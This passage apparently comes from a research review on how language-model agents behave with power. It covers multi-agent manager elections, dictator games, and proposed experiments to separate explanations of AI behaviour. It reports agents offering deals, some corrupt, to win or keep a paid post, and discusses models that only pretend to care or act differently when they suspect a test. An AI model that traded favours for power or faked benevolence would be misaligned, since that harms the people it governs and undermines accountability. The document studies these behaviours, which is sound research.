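| Model | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, unpaid post | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, paid post |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
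| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Deal-making spread from two models to five when the post was paid, and it declined when the post cost its holder three tokens a round. A five-round term paid 25 tokens in salary, so agents had a reason to campaign for it. The deal-making was mainly an effect of the contest, because agents made offers to win or keep the post. A system can therefore begin with assigned power and start seeking more as soon as the rules make power profitable. Not every offer was corrupt, since a manager who promises to reward generous contributors may just be doing the job. Seyedin and colleagues say that corrupt and legitimate offers are hard to tell apart from outside. The parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

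Incumbent managers almost never lost elections. Groups made up of a single model held 27 elections and never replaced their manager. Mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48 elections, and the post moved back and forth between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposition vote. With five voters, an incumbent can win with two votes if the other three each go to a different candidate.

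They describe this as entrenched leadership, but the single-model groups are weak evidence for it because every challenger was a copy of the incumbent. A new manager would probably have behaved much like the old one, so keeping the incumbent was not obviously a mistake. The result is more worrying as evidence about accountability, because managers have little reason to behave well if elections hardly ever remove them.

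A model's behavior without power was also a poor guide to how it managed. Grok contributed little when left alone, yet groups it permanently managed earned nearly as much as those Claude managed. GPT-4o almost always contributed but was not among the strongest elected managers. A developer who tests a system only in subordinate roles could therefore misjudge how it will act when in charge.

These numbers are rough, because the researchers ran only five trials of each set-up and published no estimates of how much the results varied. Gemini groups with no manager and no communication cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, under what seem to be the same conditions. Differences of ten or twenty points between conditions may therefore be due to chance. The researchers also told every agent to maximise its own total earnings, so an agent that traded favours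 for votes may only have been following instructions. Developers have since released models more capable than any of these six and most of those in Borah's study.

### Dictator games

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so the dictator has complete power over the outcome and no reason to fear the other player. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models in this role. Most of them usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average, according to a review of human experiments that the paper cites. When the models didn't split the money equally, they mostly gave away more than half, although Qwen was selfish more often than the others.

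The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the task to reduce the influence of any single wording, and ran each version ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. Short system prompts made little difference, but longer ones taken from DeepSeek's and Grok's products made several models more generous. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". A person's generosity would hardly depend on an abbreviation, so for some models these choices are not a stable trait.

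Complete control over someone else's money evidently did not lead these models to take it. But the money was imaginary, and a model has nothing to spend it on. Nobody had given the models a payoff formula or told them to earn as much as possible, so they had less reason to be selfish than the kings did. The study also has no subordinate role for comparison, so it can't measure how power changes the models' behavior.

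Many people would call an equal split fair, even though human dictators usually keep more. The models may have learned this norm from human writing better than they learned the practice. Among the Swiss students who later led groups, very few said beforehand that a responsible leader would harm the group, but many harmed it once they were leading. If language models learn what people say about power better than how people use it, they might behave better than human rulers in familiar moral situations. They would have less to guide them in an unfamiliar resource game, where it is less obvious which norm applies.

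### Telling the accounts apart

Incentives and options explain the systems' behavior best. A limit on taking kept GPT-5's pool from running out, GPT-4o's restraint ended in the last month, when there was no future left to consider, and deal-making became more common when the post was paid. The dictator games and the effect of the system prompts are better evidence for inheritance, though Borah's test of neutral names counts against the crudest form of it. Dai's account fits the last month under GPT-4o's king, but it fits the dictator games badly unless the models were generous only because the money had no value to them. Yudkowsky is probably right that power doesn't automatically corrupt an AI system, because some kings stayed restrained, but the others did a lot of harm without any sign that they enjoyed ruling.

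None of these experiments was designed to separate the four accounts, but a few changes would help. To test whether power affects a model's behavior beyond changing its options and incentives, researchers could have copies of the model play as kings, peasants or equals, then give them all the same private choice, such as dividing money with a stranger. If only options and incentives matter, the three groups should choose alike. If former kings kept more than former peasants, it would probably be because the model was still playing the ruler. Comparing both groups with the equals would show whether the kings had become greedier or the peasants more timid.

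Researchers could test inheritance through training. They have trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and the model then answered in German when told it was Pangolin. They could train one copy of a model on documents about AI systems that exploit the people under them, train another on documents about AI systems that govern carefully, and make both copies kings. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI characters to training data, and this experiment would show whether that helps when the AI is in charge. If the two copies behaved alike, inheritance would look much less important.

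Dai's mask is harder to distinguish from ordinary incentives, because either would make a king behave better when the peasants can remove it. Varying how much it costs the king to be kind might separate them. Suppose a king that nobody can punish or repay could give each peasant $10 at a cost to itself of ten cents, one dollar or five dollars. A king that only pretended to care would never give, while a king that cared somewhat would give when the cost was low. The experimenters should not tell it to maximise its earnings, or they would be testing obedience again. They should also hide the purpose of the choice as well as they can, since a model that suspects a test may keep pretending to care.

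To test Yudkowsky's account, researchers could check whether an AI system finds power attractive in itself. After a game, they could offer the system that played king the same role in the next game for a small fee, under rules that guarantee all players equal earnings. A system without the human adaptation would have no reason to pay. If it paid anyway, and kept paying when the researchers replaced the word "king" with a neutral name, it would probably have learned from people to value power.
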